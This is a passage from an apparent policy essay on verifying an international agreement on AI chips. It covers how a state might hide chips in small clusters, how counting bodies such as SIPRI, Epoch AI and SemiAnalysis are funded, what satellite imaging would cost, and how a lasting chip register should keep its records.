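Dispersing chips across small clusters is probably the most effective way to hide them, because it works even if permits and images stay public. If the site list covered only large data centers, a state could also leave out dozens of small clusters without breaking the rules. Lowering the minimum size would require the state to list them, but outsiders would have little chance of checking the new entries.

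### Who pays for the counting

If Russia or China disliked an estimate, its officials could easily question who paid for it. The Swedish parliament founded SIPRI, and the Swedish government still gives it an annual grant, although Sweden exports arms and appears in SIPRI's rankings. Epoch AI, a non-profit, has relied heavily on philanthropic grants, especially from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). OpenAI, one of the largest users of AI chips, also paid for Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and Epoch AI disclosed the funding only after releasing the benchmark. There is no sign that the Swedish government or OpenAI has influenced the figures for arms or chips.

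SemiAnalysis funds its work by selling its data. Customers who invest based on its figures have good reason to complain about errors, which gives the firm a stronger incentive to be accurate than most non-profits have. But the firm can't publish all its data and still sell it, so it's poorly suited to running a public register.

Philanthropic money can also run out. NISAT's database of small arms ended for lack of funds. The cost of images alone would be manageable. Four images a year of each of 300 sites, at $300 to $3,000 an image, would cost $360,000 to $3.6 million a year. Analysts' salaries would add to that, and the work would have to continue for as long as the agreement did. Several governments on different sides could share the cost, ideally through an endowment, so that none of them could end the work by withdrawing its grant after an unwelcome finding.

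A lasting register would also need better records than SIPRI or Epoch AI now publishes. It should list the number of chips by model as well as the total in H100e, because researchers have already changed how they calculate that unit. It should subtract chips that have failed or gone out of use, which SIPRI does not have to do because it counts deliveries. Each entry should name its source, and the compilers should keep a dated copy of every release. The team that counts chips should work separately from the team that measures buildings and compare results only after both have finished.
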